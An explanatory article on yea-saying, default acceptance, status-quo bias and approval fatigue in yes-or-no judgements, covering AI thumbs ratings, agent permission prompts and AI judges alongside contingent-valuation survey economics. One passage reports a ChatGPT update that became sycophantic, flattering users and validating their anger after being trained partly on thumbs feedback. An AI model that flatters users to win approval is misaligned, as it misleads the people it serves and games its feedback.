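# Status-quo and acceptance bias in yes-or-no approval of AI outputs and model changes

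## What does a yes-or-no approval record?

Status quo bias and acceptance bias can both lead people to approve or reject a proposal for reasons other than its merits. Someone with a status quo bias favors the current option because it is current. Someone with an acceptance bias approves proposals they would reject if they weighed them. Economists and survey researchers have studied both biases for decades, mostly in people answering questionnaires. The biases also matter in artificial intelligence, where a person or another AI system often judges a single answer, proposed action or new version of a model by approving or rejecting it. Developers often treat the approval rate, the share of items approved, as a measure of quality, but whether they should depends on why reviewers approve the items.

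### Where approvals come from

The most familiar case is the pair of thumb icons under a chatbot's answer. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, reported that clicking either thumb in OpenAI's ChatGPT, as of May 2023, opened a window for a written comment. Users who asked for a second answer could mark it better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu concluded that such features encourage simple, frequent feedback about performance and discourage discussion among users. Microsoft's guidance for designers of AI products lists thumbs, yes/no and like/dislike as options for collecting feedback to train the system and make decisions about its deployment.

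AI agents, which carry out actions on a computer as well as answering questions, can ask users to approve an action before taking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. This approval lets the action go ahead, whereas a thumbs-up comes afterwards and commits nobody to anything.

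AI judges, language models that rate or approve the outputs of AI systems, do some of the approving. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models mark all the feedback as valid or invalid. They used models as judges because new models appear every few weeks, developers have to decide whether to switch, and human checking is slow. Labelling the feedback from five of the models took people an estimated 200 hours.

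A decision to release a new model version is a single yes that rests on many smaller ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made that decision for ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had its own experts try the candidate, and then gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. In April 2025 an update did well on most of these checks. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user signals were positive. Within days the company began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. Thumbs data had also been one of the reward signals (scores that training pushes a model to raise) used to train the update. The same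 kind of feedback therefore helped both to shape the model and to clear it for release, so any bias in that feedback could enter at both stages.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) list approval votes as one of several feedback formats, alongside pairwise comparisons, rankings and numerical ratings. They want any format to be natural to give, informative about people's preferences and values, and usable for aligning an AI system. A yes or no is easy to give and use, but how informative it is depends on what besides the item's merit can lead someone to say yes.

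### Four biases that are easy to confuse

Acquiescence, which economists call yea-saying, is a tendency to agree or answer yes regardless of the question. Suppose a rater answers yes to "Is this answer free of errors?" and, a little later, yes to "Does this answer contain errors?" about the same text. The two answers contradict each other, and the most likely explanation is acquiescence.

Default acceptance means letting a proposal through because yes is the easy, expected or preselected answer. For example, a developer in the middle of a task sees a permission prompt with "approve" already highlighted and presses Enter. If Enter had meant "reject", the same developer might well have rejected the request. The developer need not be an agreeable person for this to happen, because the answer came from a layout that someone else chose.

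Status quo bias is favouring an option because it is the current one, more than its merits or the cost or effort of switching justify. For example, a team that uses model A might reject model B, but would have rejected A if it had started with B. If the team stays with A because switching would take a month of rewriting, however, it has a reason, and its refusal is not evidence of bias.

Habituation is a decline in attention to a prompt as it recurs. Unlike acquiescence, which can appear at the first question, habituation develops only over a series of prompts. Anthropic's engineers call it "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a company study in which paid testers caught a planted dangerous command less often after they had answered many prompts.

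The four affect approval in different ways. Acquiescence and default acceptance raise it, while status quo bias lowers approval of a change. A person asked to approve a new model version may therefore be drawn towards yes by the form of the question and towards no by its content. If the question is instead "Shall we keep the current model?", status quo bias also favours yes. Habituation leads reviewers to stop reading and give the easiest answer, which on a permission prompt is usually yes.

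### The approval equation

A little algebra shows what an approval rate can and cannot reveal. Let q be the share of items that deserve a yes, and h the approval rate of those items. Let f be the false approval rate, the share of items deserving a no that nevertheless receive a yes. The overall approval rate A is then

A = q·h + (1 − q)·f

The term q·h is the share of items that are good and approved, and (1 − q)·f is the share that are bad and approved. Jain and colleagues use this equation for their AI judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classical relationship for misclassification and traces the standard way of solving it for q to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

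A hypothetical approval rate of 97% could arise in several ways. Perhaps 97% of the items are good and the reviewer judges every item correctly. Perhaps only 85% are good, and the reviewer approves all of those and 80% of the bad ones, since 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.97. The rate could be 97% even if half the items are bad, provided the reviewer approves nearly all the bad ones.

| Good items (q) | Approval of good items (h) | Approval of bad items (f) | Approval rate (A) | Bad items among those approved |
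|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| 85% | 100% | 80% | 97% | 12% |
| 50% | 100% | 94% | 97% | 48% |

A reviewer could plausibly produce the numbers in the 85% case by reading one item in five, judging it perfectly, and approving the other four unread. Nobody could tell this reviewer from a careful one with better material by the approval rate alone. A high rate therefore shows neither bias nor quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out the extreme case, in which an AI judge that calls every response correct gives a score of 100% whatever the true accuracy.

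Rearranging the equation brings out something that matters more for comparing two versions of a model:

A = f + q·(h − f)

Quality affects the approval rate only through the gap h − f, which measures how well the reviewer tells good items from bad. In the 85% case the gap is 0.20. If developers raise the share of good outputs from 85% to 95%, the approval rate rises only from 97% to 99%. With a perfect reviewer, it would have risen by ten points. Two versions with nearly equal approval rates may be equally good, or the reviewer may have barely been able to tell them apart. The rate can also rise without any improvement in quality. If the reviewer tires and f goes from 80% to 90% while q stays at 85%, A rises from 97% to 98.5%.

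The biases change h and f. Acquiescence and default acceptance raise f, and they also raise h unless it is already at its maximum. Status quo bias against a change lowers both. Suppose a fifth of reviewers refuse any new version without looking, the rest judge perfectly, and 85% of the proposed versions deserve a yes. The approval rate is then 68%, which understates the share of versions that deserve approval. A habit of saying yes and a habit of refusing change could also offset each other, leaving an approval rate that is about right even though many individual decisions are wrong.

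All of this assumes that somebody can say which items deserve a yes. That is easy for a command that would delete a production database without authority, but it may not be for a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an AI classifier to find the ones with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The classifier makes mistakes, and it flagged potential rather than actual harm. The users' approval may have been sincere, and it was correct if the standard is satisfaction at the time, but some of it was false approval if the standard is their longer-term interests. Because a sincere yes can count towards f,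 anyone who reports a false approval rate has to state the standard behind it.

### Other explanations for a high rate

People may approve most items because the items are good, rather than out of a habit of saying yes. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Raters may approve an answer they think poorly of out of politeness, for example because the developer is sitting across the table. Politeness looks like acquiescence in the totals, but it depends on the audience and should shrink when ratings are anonymous. Raters may also be inattentive, which raises the approval rate when yes is the easiest button to press. If they click at random, the rate moves towards 50%, which would be a decrease for most AI products.

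Selection is a third way to reach the same 97%, even if every rating is honest and attentive. Most users never click the thumbs, and those who do may differ from the rest. Microsoft's guidance warns that people with moderate views tend to stay silent. If satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating than dissatisfied ones, the approval rate comes out too high. To give another calculated example, if 85% of users were satisfied and they were a little under six times as likely as the others to leave a rating, 97% of ratings would be positive.

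When feedback is voluntary, the thumbs-up rate can understate approval as easily as inflate it. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that users of deployed language models leave feedback far more often when something has broken. They cite one deployment in which 34% of the feedback was positive while the estimated true quality was 83%. For selection alone to produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to be roughly nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% calls for some caution because it is an estimate from an earlier publication of the same method, and the new paper's own tests use simulated feedback. But the direction of the gap is plausible. Sharma and colleagues likewise warn that their thumbs data differ from Claude's general traffic and may over-represent problematic interactions. Permission prompts are much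 less affected because the agent waits for an answer, though they still leave out users who have switched the prompts off.

### The comparison with contingent valuation

Contingent valuation is a survey method for estimating what people would pay for a good that has no market price, such as a clean lake. In its dichotomous-choice form, respondents read a description of a programme and answer yes or no to a single price, called the bid. For example, they may be asked, "Would you vote for this if it cost your household $50 a year?" This closely resembles AI approval because respondents give one binary answer to one proposal, and there is usually no later purchase to show whether they meant it. Economists have therefore had to work out how much of a yes is yea-saying.

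Approving an AI output differs from answering a contingent-valuation question in several ways. A valuation question includes a price, which researchers can vary between respondents; if nearly as many people say yes at $500 as at $5, the yes answers are unreliable. A thumbs-up has no price, so it doesn't allow this check. Habituation also matters far more for AI approvals, because a programmer may answer hundreds of permission prompts in a week, while respondents in a valuation survey usually answer one question or a few. Researchers can, however, slip a dangerous command in among ordinary prompts and count how many people approve it, because that prompt has a right answer. There is often no right answer to what a lake is worth to someone. No published study appears to have run a full contingent-valuation test on AI approvals, so for now the findings from valuation surveys apply to them only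 by analogy.

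## Do yes-or-no questions inflate stated values?

People usually state a higher value for a good when asked in a survey to accept or reject a price than when asked to name one. Yea-saying probably accounts for part of the difference. Economists disagree about how much, because asking people to name a price has its own faults and because respondents rarely have to pay in either case.

### From yes answers to a dollar value

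Researchers learn very little from a single answer in a dichotomous-choice survey. If someone says yes to a bid of $20, the good is worth at least $20 to her, and if she says no, it is worth less. They therefore randomly assign different bids to different people. The people who see $5 should then resemble the people who see $50, so any difference in the share who say yes should be due to the price.

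The researchers then plot the share of yes answers against the bid. The curve should start near 100% and fall towards zero as the bid rises. Median willingness to pay is the bid at which half of the respondents say yes, and the mean is the area under the curve. For example, someone who would pay up to $30 says yes to every bid up to $30 and no to every bid above it, so her curve is a rectangle one unit high and 30 wide, with an area of 30. The curve for the whole sample is the average of the individual curves, so the area under it is the mean willingness to pay.

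In practice a survey uses only a handful of bids, so researchers have to estimate the curve between and beyond them. When the answers are tidy, the method hardly matters. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) calculates willingness to pay in six ways for a textbook exercise in which the yes share falls from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50. Every result is between $18 and $21.

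Bishop and Heberlein introduced the yes-or-no format in 1979, in a study of goose-hunting permits in Wisconsin. They also sent hunters real cheques for their permits, to compare survey answers with what hunters actually did. Boyce and McCollum describe the study in Bergstrom's *Benefits & Costs Transfer in Natural Resource Planning* (1993), a collection of working papers. They quote a later conclusion by Bishop, Heberlein and Kealy that survey values "could easily be in error by 50% or more".

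The format gained official backing after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon had paid for studies that attacked contingent valuation, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was fit for assessing damages. The panel gave it qualified approval in 1993. According to *Elicitation and truncation effects in contingent valuation studies* (Bateman, Langford and colleagues, 1995), the panel's guidelines asked researchers to present the question as a referendum vote on a specific tax, interview at least 1,000 people, offer "no answer" as an option, and ask people why they voted that way. If a design had to err, the panel preferred that it understate values. The panel also made its endorsement conditional on researchers minimising the effect of social pressure in the interview, so it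 was aware that some people might say yes to please the interviewer.

### Comparisons with other formats

The simplest way to test the yes-or-no format is to split a sample at random, ask one half to accept or reject a bid, and ask the other half to name an amount. If both questions measure the same thing, the two halves should give similar values. Bateman and colleagues reviewed the comparisons economists had made by the mid-1990s. Yes-or-no questions gave higher values in three, there was no significant difference in one, and the reverse occurred in none. Boyle, Johnson and colleagues, in Bergstrom's collection, made three more comparisons and got a higher average from the yes-or-no question in two of them. In the third, which concerned oil spills, a few people who were asked for an amount named very large ones.

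Holmes and Kramer (1995), in *An independent sample test of yea-saying and starting point bias*, compared yes-or-no questions with a payment card, a printed list of amounts from which the respondent circles one. Both the average value and the spread of values depended on the format. The details below come from a 1993 working paper that appears to describe an earlier version of the study. The survey concerned the spruce and fir forests on the peaks of the southern Appalachians, where a European insect was killing the trees. Holmes and Kramer sent randomly chosen households a questionnaire with photographs of the damage, and asked what each household would pay to protect the areas that were still healthy. Half received the payment card, and half received a yes-or-no question about a single amount. Of the households surveyed, 52% replied, giving 486 responses.

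About 41% of the people who received a bid said yes. The yes share stayed roughly constant between $15 and $100, although people should be much less willing to pay $100 than $15. Holmes and Kramer used the payment-card answers to predict how people with a given income, age and interest in the outdoors would respond to each bid. The predicted yes share dropped rapidly above $10 or $20, depending on the version of the prediction. The average value from the yes-or-no question was about five times the average from the payment card.

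Holmes and Kramer also reported that unexpected yeses were more common among people who were older, had lower incomes, or had not heard about the insect damage. That result deserves little weight because they counted a yes as unexpected if the person's predicted value was below the bid, and they had calculated the predicted value from the same characteristics. Older and poorer people had lower predicted values, so their yeses were more likely to count as unexpected whatever their reasons.

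They explain the gap with a finding from psychology that people choosing between two options often pick the one that is better on the most important attribute, without weighing that attribute against the others. Someone who has to circle an amount thinks about money, while someone who has to answer yes or no may think mainly about whether saving the forest is right, and say yes because it is. That yes is sincere, but it expresses support for a cause rather than agreement to a price. On this account, the answer still exaggerates what the person would pay, but "yea-saying" is a misleading name for it, because the same person would say no to a proposal to cut the forest down.

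### A model of yea-saying

A simple model shows how much damage habitual yeses can do. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents say yes whatever the bid, and that everyone else answers truthfully. Let S(t) be the true share of people who are willing to pay t. At a bid of t, the yea-sayers contribute *a* to the yes share. The others, who make up 1 − a of the sample, say yes only if the good is worth at least t to them, so they contribute (1 − a)·S(t). Adding the two gives

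P(yes at bid t) = a + (1 − a)·S(t)

This assumes that yea-sayers value the good about as much as everyone else does. The formula is the approval equation in another form. The share of people who ought to say yes, q, is now S(t), all of them say yes (h = 1), and the false approval rate f is *a*. Because researchers choose the bid t, they can raise it until q is close to zero and see how many people still say yes.

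As an illustration, let *a* be 0.15, and let S fall in a straight line from 1 at $0 to 0 at $100.

| Bid | True share willing to pay | Share who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $25 | 75% | 79% |
| $50 | 50% | 58% |
| $75 | 25% | 36% |
| $100 | 0% | 15% |
| $200 | 0% | 15% |

The true mean is the area under the true curve, a triangle with an area of $50. Under the observed curve between $0 and $100, the yea-sayers add 0.15 × 100 = $15 and the truthful respondents add 0.85 × 50 = $42.50, so a researcher who cuts the curve off at $100 estimates a mean of $57.50. If the researcher cuts it off at $200, the yea-sayers add another 0.15 × 100 = $15 and the estimate rises to $72.50, although nobody in this example would pay more than $100. In general, if the cutoff is T (at or above $100) and the true mean is μ, the overestimate is a·(T − μ), which grows without limit as T increases.

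Economists disagree about where to make the cut for reasons unrelated to yea-saying. As Bateman and colleagues explain, some stop at the highest bid in the survey because everything beyond it is guesswork. Others extend the curve because a yes to the highest bid shows only that the person would pay at least that much. Extending it is sound if the people who say yes to the highest bid are telling the truth, but it multiplies the error if they are yea-sayers. The median is much less sensitive. In the example, half of the respondents say yes at about $59, against a true median of $50, wherever the researcher makes the cut.

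A deliberately cautious calculation only partly protects against yea-saying. The Turnbull method, which many economists use, credits each person with no more than the highest bid the data show they would accept. With bids of $25, $50, $75 and $100, it would give about $47 in the example, slightly below the true mean, because its downward bias happens to be larger than the upward bias from yea-saying. Adding a $200 bid would raise the estimate to about $62.

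Fitting a smooth curve to the answers can make the error larger. In *Empirical implications of response acquiescence in discrete‐choice contingent valuation*, Yeung, Smith and colleagues (2006) asked physicians whether they would pay a stated amount to computerise their clinics, then asked an open question about the value. A physician who accepts a price and then names a lower maximum has contradicted the original yes. Yeung and colleagues found evidence of yea-saying, and found that the usual statistical methods, which assume a particular shape for the curve, could magnify the bias by an amount that depended on the shape. One possible reason is that a smooth curve has to reach zero eventually, so if 15% of people still say yes at the highest bid, the curve may have to extend well past that bid.

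Asking the same people both questions avoids differences between samples, but the order of the questions may have influenced the answers. Some physicians may have named a figure close to the bid to seem consistent, which would hide yea-saying. Others may have become more cautious when they had to name their own figure, which would exaggerate yea-saying.

### Yeses at very high bids

If almost nobody could want the good at a given price, nearly every yes at that price is a mistake, so the share of yes answers directly estimates *a*. A very high bid therefore measures mistaken yeses in a valuation survey, much as a planted bad answer can when someone reviews AI outputs.

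Kanninen, in a working paper in Bergstrom's collection, discusses a survey in which McFadden and Leonard asked people what they would pay to preserve the Selway-Bitterroot Wilderness in the north-western United States. Of the 43 people who received a bid of $2,000, 15.4%, or about half a dozen, said yes. When McFadden and Leonard dropped all 43 from their sample of 365, the estimated mean fell by nearly half, from $489 to $263.

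Kanninen checked whether ordinary statistical error could explain such results. She calculated that in a hypothetical survey with a true mean of $160, raising the top bid from $700 to $2,000, a price almost nobody would accept, should make the estimate about 8% too low. In the real surveys, high bids had raised the estimate, so she concluded that the share of people who said yes at high prices was suspect.

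She then fitted a version of the yea-saying model to a survey about protecting wetlands in California's San Joaquin Valley. She estimated *a* at 0.20, and allowing for it reduced estimated mean willingness to pay by 25%. She also used answers to a follow-up bid, because a single yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a yea-sayer from someone who values the wetlands highly. Including *a* improved the model's overall fit only slightly, so the evidence for yea-saying is weaker than the 0.20 estimate might suggest.

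The choice of bids can affect how respondents answer as well as the values calculated from their answers. Boyle, MacDonald and colleagues (1998), in *Bid Design and Yea Saying in Single-Bounded, Dichotomous-Choice Questions*, compared designs with two bids, five bids and many bids, using simulations and a field experiment. They found signs of yea-saying, which was worse when the bids were concentrated at a few high prices. A researcher who adds high bids to detect yea-saying may therefore also make the estimate of the mean less accurate.

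Yea-saying probably varies with the price, so a fixed share of people who say yes to anything is too simple a description. In Holmes and Kramer's survey, the yes share was roughly constant between $15 and $100, which looks like a high rate of yea-saying, but only one person in 21 said yes at $500. Evidently, most people who would agree to $100 despite doubts stop and think when the price is absurd. If so, the yes share at a very high price understates the bias at moderate prices, where most respondents are. It can also overstate the bias, because some of those yeses may come from wealthy enthusiasts or from people who do not believe they will be billed.

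Unsure respondents may also treat the bid as a hint about what the good is worth. This is anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later answer toward it. Bateman and colleagues point out that anchoring can work in either direction. Mostly high bids raise the estimated mean and mostly low bids reduce it, whereas yea-saying can only raise it.

### The case for the yes-or-no question

When two question formats produce different values, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which. The fivefold difference in Holmes and Kramer could mean that the yes-or-no question exaggerated values, that the payment card understated them, or both.

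Open questions can understate how much people value something. Most people have never had to put a price on a wetland, and someone who is unsure may give a low figure to be safe. Others state what they think their share of the cost would be, even if the good is worth more to them. Some deliberately understate their value because they expect the government to provide the good anyway and hope to pay less for it. Bateman and colleagues found traces of this last motive when they asked visitors to the Norfolk Broads, an English wetland, how much extra tax they would pay to prevent flooding. Of 862 people who received an open question, 131 refused to pay anything, and almost a quarter of them said that someone else should pay. They cite reviews that very roughly put stated values at 60% to 95% of true values when people have a reason to let others pay.

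Open answers can also be too high. The mean open answer in the Broads survey was £67.19, but it fell to £46.76 without the top 5% of answers. Several of the highest bidders offered more than they spent in a year on all recreation and environmental causes, in some cases five times as much. An open question is therefore a poor baseline for measuring yea-saying, though most comparisons use one.

The strongest theoretical support for yes-or-no questions comes from Carson and Groves, who argued in 2007 that such questions can reward truthful answers. Suppose the government will hold a vote on a programme that would cost every household $50 in tax, and will act on the result. If the programme is worth $70 to you, voting no only reduces your chance of gaining $20. If it is worth $30 to you, voting yes only increases your chance of losing $20. You therefore do best to vote honestly, whatever you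 expect others to do. An open question doesn't reward honesty in this way, because people who think the average answer will decide the matter have a reason to exaggerate, and those who think they will be charged what they say have a reason to understate.

The argument holds only if respondents believe that their answers could affect the decision, payment would be compulsory if the programme went ahead, and there is only one question. If payment is voluntary, someone who likes the cause can say yes to encourage a fundraising campaign and then not contribute. Of the 51 studies that Whitehead and colleagues examined, 22% asked about donations or other voluntary payments, so the argument does not apply to the results of those studies.

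Willingness to pay also depends on whether people trust that the money will be spent as promised. When Bateman and colleagues tested different ways of paying for flood defences in the Broads, 46.5% of respondents offered nothing to an unspecified charity, 23.1% offered nothing to a dedicated fund, and only 11.8% offered nothing through taxes. Many said they did not trust the funds to spend the money on the Broads. They disliked paying tax but thought tax money would reach the flood defences.

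Even when all the conditions hold, Carson and Groves's argument shows only that people have nothing to gain by answering dishonestly, not that they will think before answering. A respondent who says yes out of habit, or to please the interviewer, is not trying to influence the policy and may not notice the incentive. A believable tax bill probably makes people pay more attention. Whitehead and colleagues also cite an experiment by Carson, Groves and List in support of the theory.

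In their 2017 recommendations for surveys of this kind, Johnston and colleagues favoured a single yes-or-no question because of its incentives and the evidence that its answers are valid. According to Whitehead and colleagues, economists now generally regard this format as the "gold standard".

Whitehead and colleagues also show that the data fall short of that description. They reconstructed 120 sets of answers from the 51 studies, which appeared between 1990 and 2022. The average sample was 433 people, less than half of what the NOAA panel had recommended. In 22% of the comparisons between bids, the share of people saying yes did not fall as the price rose. At the highest bid, an average of 23% still said yes. For 18% of the data sets, a standard method gave a negative average value, which would mean that people had to be paid to accept the good. Another common method, which rules out negative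 values, gave results four times as large on average.

Small samples explain some of this. With an average of 71 people at each bid, the yes share will sometimes rise with the price by chance, and Whitehead and colleagues found that larger samples reduced the problems. The 23% at the highest bid is harder to interpret, because yea-saying would produce it, but so would honest answers if researchers had set that bid too low.

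### Yea-saying and hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the overstatement that comes from not having to pay. Suppose someone tells an interviewer she would give $20 a year to protect a river. She has thought about the question and means what she says, but when the request for money arrives, she has a car to repair and gives nothing. Her answer was not yea-saying, because she would have named about the same amount if asked an open question and would have said no to a proposal to stop protecting the river. Hanemann, in *Some Issues in Continuous- and Discrete-Response Contingent Valuation Studies*, considers hypothetical bias the most serious problem with contingent valuation.

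The effect can be large even without a yes-or-no question about price. In an experiment in Bergstrom's collection, Boyce and McCollum studied hunters who had applied for permits to hunt bison in Alaska. They asked some what they would hypothetically pay for a permit, and about 70% of those who replied named a positive amount. They invited others to make a real offer, and only about a third of those who replied did so. Inconvenience may explain part of this difference, because real bidders had to send a cashier's cheque or money order for the full amount before they knew whether they would get a permit.

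To separate hypothetical bias from the effect of question format, researchers have to vary both the format and whether the payment is real. Brown, Champ and colleagues (1996) did this in *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?* They used open and yes-or-no requests for donations to an environmental cause, and for each format they compared people who actually paid with people who only said what they would do. The format mattered far more when the payment was hypothetical, whereas a fixed habit of yea-saying should have raised the value by a similar amount in both cases. Brown and colleagues concluded that yes-or-no questions produce higher values for reasons that depend on the survey being hypothetical.

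On this evidence the two biases reinforce each other, because people can more easily say yes out of politeness or support for a cause when they don't have to pay. The result may not hold everywhere, since a yes-or-no request and a payment card still gave different values when economists collected actual payments for wind-generated electricity. By analogy with the donations, thumbs ratings of AI answers should be more prone to easy approval than permission prompts, where approval has an immediate effect. But a user who sees no risk in a command may approve it just as easily.

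Some critics think these problems can't be fixed. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes the economist Jerry Hausman's view that the method is "hopeless" and that having no number is better than using one from a contingent-valuation survey. Hypothetical bias is one of his three main objections. The chapter replies that some anomalies economists first noticed in these surveys also occur in real markets. People who spend their own money are also influenced by how a seller presents a choice, so real payment reduces hypothetical bias but doesn't guarantee that a yes reflects careful thought.

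## Do answers change when the question is repeated?

Repeating a question often changes the answer, but not always in the same direction. People tend to become less willing to pay when they are given a second price in a valuation survey, whereas programmers tend to refuse less often when an AI agent repeatedly asks them for permission. Economists have studied follow-up prices for more than thirty years, but most of the research on agents' requests dates from 2026 and has not ruled out several explanations.

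### The double-bounded question

Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen (1991) showed in *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* that researchers can learn more about how much each person values a good by asking twice. Someone who accepts the first price is then asked about a higher one, and someone who refuses it is asked about a lower one. If a respondent accepts $50 and then refuses $80, her value lies between the two, which is why economists call the question double-bounded.

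Let S(t) again be the share of people who are willing to pay at least t. With a first bid of $50 and follow-ups of $80 and $30, the four possible pairs of answers should occur in these proportions:

- yes, yes: S(80)
- yes, no: S(50) − S(80)
- no, yes: S(30) − S(50)
- no, no: 1 − S(30)

The researcher then looks for the curve S that makes the observed answers most likely. Narrower ranges give the estimate a smaller margin of error for the same number of interviews. Hanemann and colleagues applied the method to a survey of Californians about the San Joaquin Valley wetlands.

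The second question helps more when the researcher chose the first bid poorly. Suppose values follow a bell-shaped (logistic) curve whose spread is known, so that only the median has to be estimated. If the first bid equals the median and the follow-ups are at the quartiles, the second answers add as much information as surveying 25% more people. If the first bid is so high that 90% of people refuse it, a follow-up at the median adds as much information as tripling the sample.

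Strazzera and Calia (1999), in *Bias and Efficiency of Single vs Double Bound Models for Contingent Valuation*, compared one-question and two-question estimates on simulated data. The estimates were similar even in small samples, and the two-question estimates were more precise. But simulated respondents react to a second price only as programmed.

### Why the two answers disagree

The calculation above assumes that the same value lies behind both answers. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, dropped that assumption and let each answer have its own value. They found that the two values were highly correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical could severely distort the estimate. In a reply, Cameron and Quiggin (1998) acknowledged a programming error in the conventional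 model they had used for comparison. They stood by their warning, but correcting the error changed that model's results, so the size of the distortion reported in 1994 is unreliable. There is also evidence beyond the 1994 article that the answers disagree. Kang and Haab (2006), in *Inconsistent responses in the dichotomous choice contingent valuation with follow-up questions*, cite several studies in which the second answers implied a lower average value than the first.

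Some economists attribute the fall to what people infer from a new price, which can give them a reason to say no whether it is higher or lower than the first. A respondent who agreed to pay $50 for a clean-up programme and then hears that it might cost $80 may suspect that the government is asking for more than it needs and will waste the rest. A respondent who refused $50 and then hears $30 may suspect that the programme offered is now a cheaper, worse one.

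Others think the second price makes the survey feel like haggling, where a buyer who hears a second price learns that the price is negotiable and may hold out for a third. Mitchell and Carson suggested in 1989 that respondents answer the first question truthfully and the second strategically. This fits the theory of Carson and Groves, in which respondents have an incentive to answer a yes-or-no question honestly only if it is the only question.

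DeShazo (2002), in *Designing Transactions without Framing Effects in Iterative Question Formats*, offered an explanation that applies only when the second price is higher. It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Once someone has agreed to pay $50, that deal becomes the reference point, and paying $80 for the same thing feels like losing $30. Someone who refused the first price has no deal to lose, so a lower second price should cause no such bias.

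Kang and Haab worked out how to tell these explanations apart. An example survey uses two prices, $50 and $80, and randomly picks which one each respondent sees first. People who accept $50 are then asked about $80, and people who refuse $80 are then asked about $50. If everyone has one fixed value, the share who accept $80 when they see it first should equal the share who accept $50 and then $80, because both groups consist of the people with a value of at least $80. The table lists this and similar predictions.

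| Behaviour between the questions | Accepting $80 | Switching answers | Refusing $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values stay fixed | Equally common at once and after accepting $50 | Yes-then-no and no-then-yes equally common | Equally common at once and after refusing $80 |
| Values vary at random | More common at once | Equally common | More common at once |
| Values fall at any second question | More common at once | Yes-then-no more common | More common after refusing $80 |
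| Values fall only after a yes | More common at once | Yes-then-no more common | Equally common |

If people's values vary at random, someone who feels generous for a moment can accept $80 when it comes first, but has to feel generous twice to accept $50 and then $80. A drop in acceptance at the higher price therefore doesn't prove that the second question made anyone less willing to pay. It is better evidence if more people switch from yes to no than from no to yes. This imbalance still appears when values both fall and vary at random. Refusals of $50 are not reliable evidence in that case, because the two effects push them in opposite directions.

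When Kang and Haab applied the method, the pattern differed between surveys and between price ranges within a survey. They concluded that no single explanation could cover all the results, and that economists had "grossly exaggerated" the benefits of follow-up questions. That seems fair where the second answer comes from a changed value, because the follow-up then gives a more precise estimate of something the researcher didn't set out to measure.

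### Anchoring on the first bid

Anchoring could also change the second answer, even if the respondent suspects nothing and is not bargaining. Economists usually describe it with a model that Herriges and Shogren published in 1996:

W2 = (1 − g)·W1 + g·B1

Here W1 is the person's value before seeing a price, B1 is the first bid, and W2 is the value she uses for the second answer. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the first bid anchors her. At 0 she ignores the bid, and at 1 she takes it as her new value.

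If g is 0.3, someone with an original value of $85 accepts a first bid of $50, and her revised value is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 50 = $74.50. She then refuses a follow-up bid of $80, which she would have accepted at her original value. With these numbers, the same happens to everyone whose original value was between $80 and about $93.

Anchoring has the opposite effect on people whose original value is below the first bid. Someone with an original value of $25 refuses $50, but her value then rises to 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 50 = $32.50. She now accepts a follow-up of $30, which she would have refused before. So anchoring makes people more likely to refuse the follow-up if they accepted the first bid and more likely to accept it if they refused, whereas haggling makes them more likely to refuse it in both cases.

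Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation*, modelled anchoring and yea-saying together. They applied the model to a survey about the health benefits of cleaner air in three large urban areas of Taiwan, and found strong anchoring but no statistically significant yea-saying. Ignoring the two biases would have led them to seriously underestimate willingness to pay, whereas yea-saying alone leads to overestimates. A noisy estimate could have missed a small yea-saying effect, but the result suggests that researchers should not assume yea-saying is the cause of odd answers to follow-up bids.

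A more recent experiment separated anchoring from the yes-or-no answers. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, surveyed 1,494 people in Spain about the value of good health. Each respondent chose between their own life and an alternative life with perfect health but less money to spend. The first offer cut their spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%, assigned at random. The second offer was larger or smaller depending on the first answer. Everyone then stated the exact sacrifice they would accept.

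The size of the first offer made a large difference. Among people who started at 12.5%, 46% indicated that they would give up more than a quarter of their spending, compared with 60% of those who started at 25% and 69% of those who started at 50%. Compared with starting at 25%, starting at 12.5% lowered the exact amount people said they would give up by 6.6 percentage points of spending, and starting at 50% raised it by 9.9 points.

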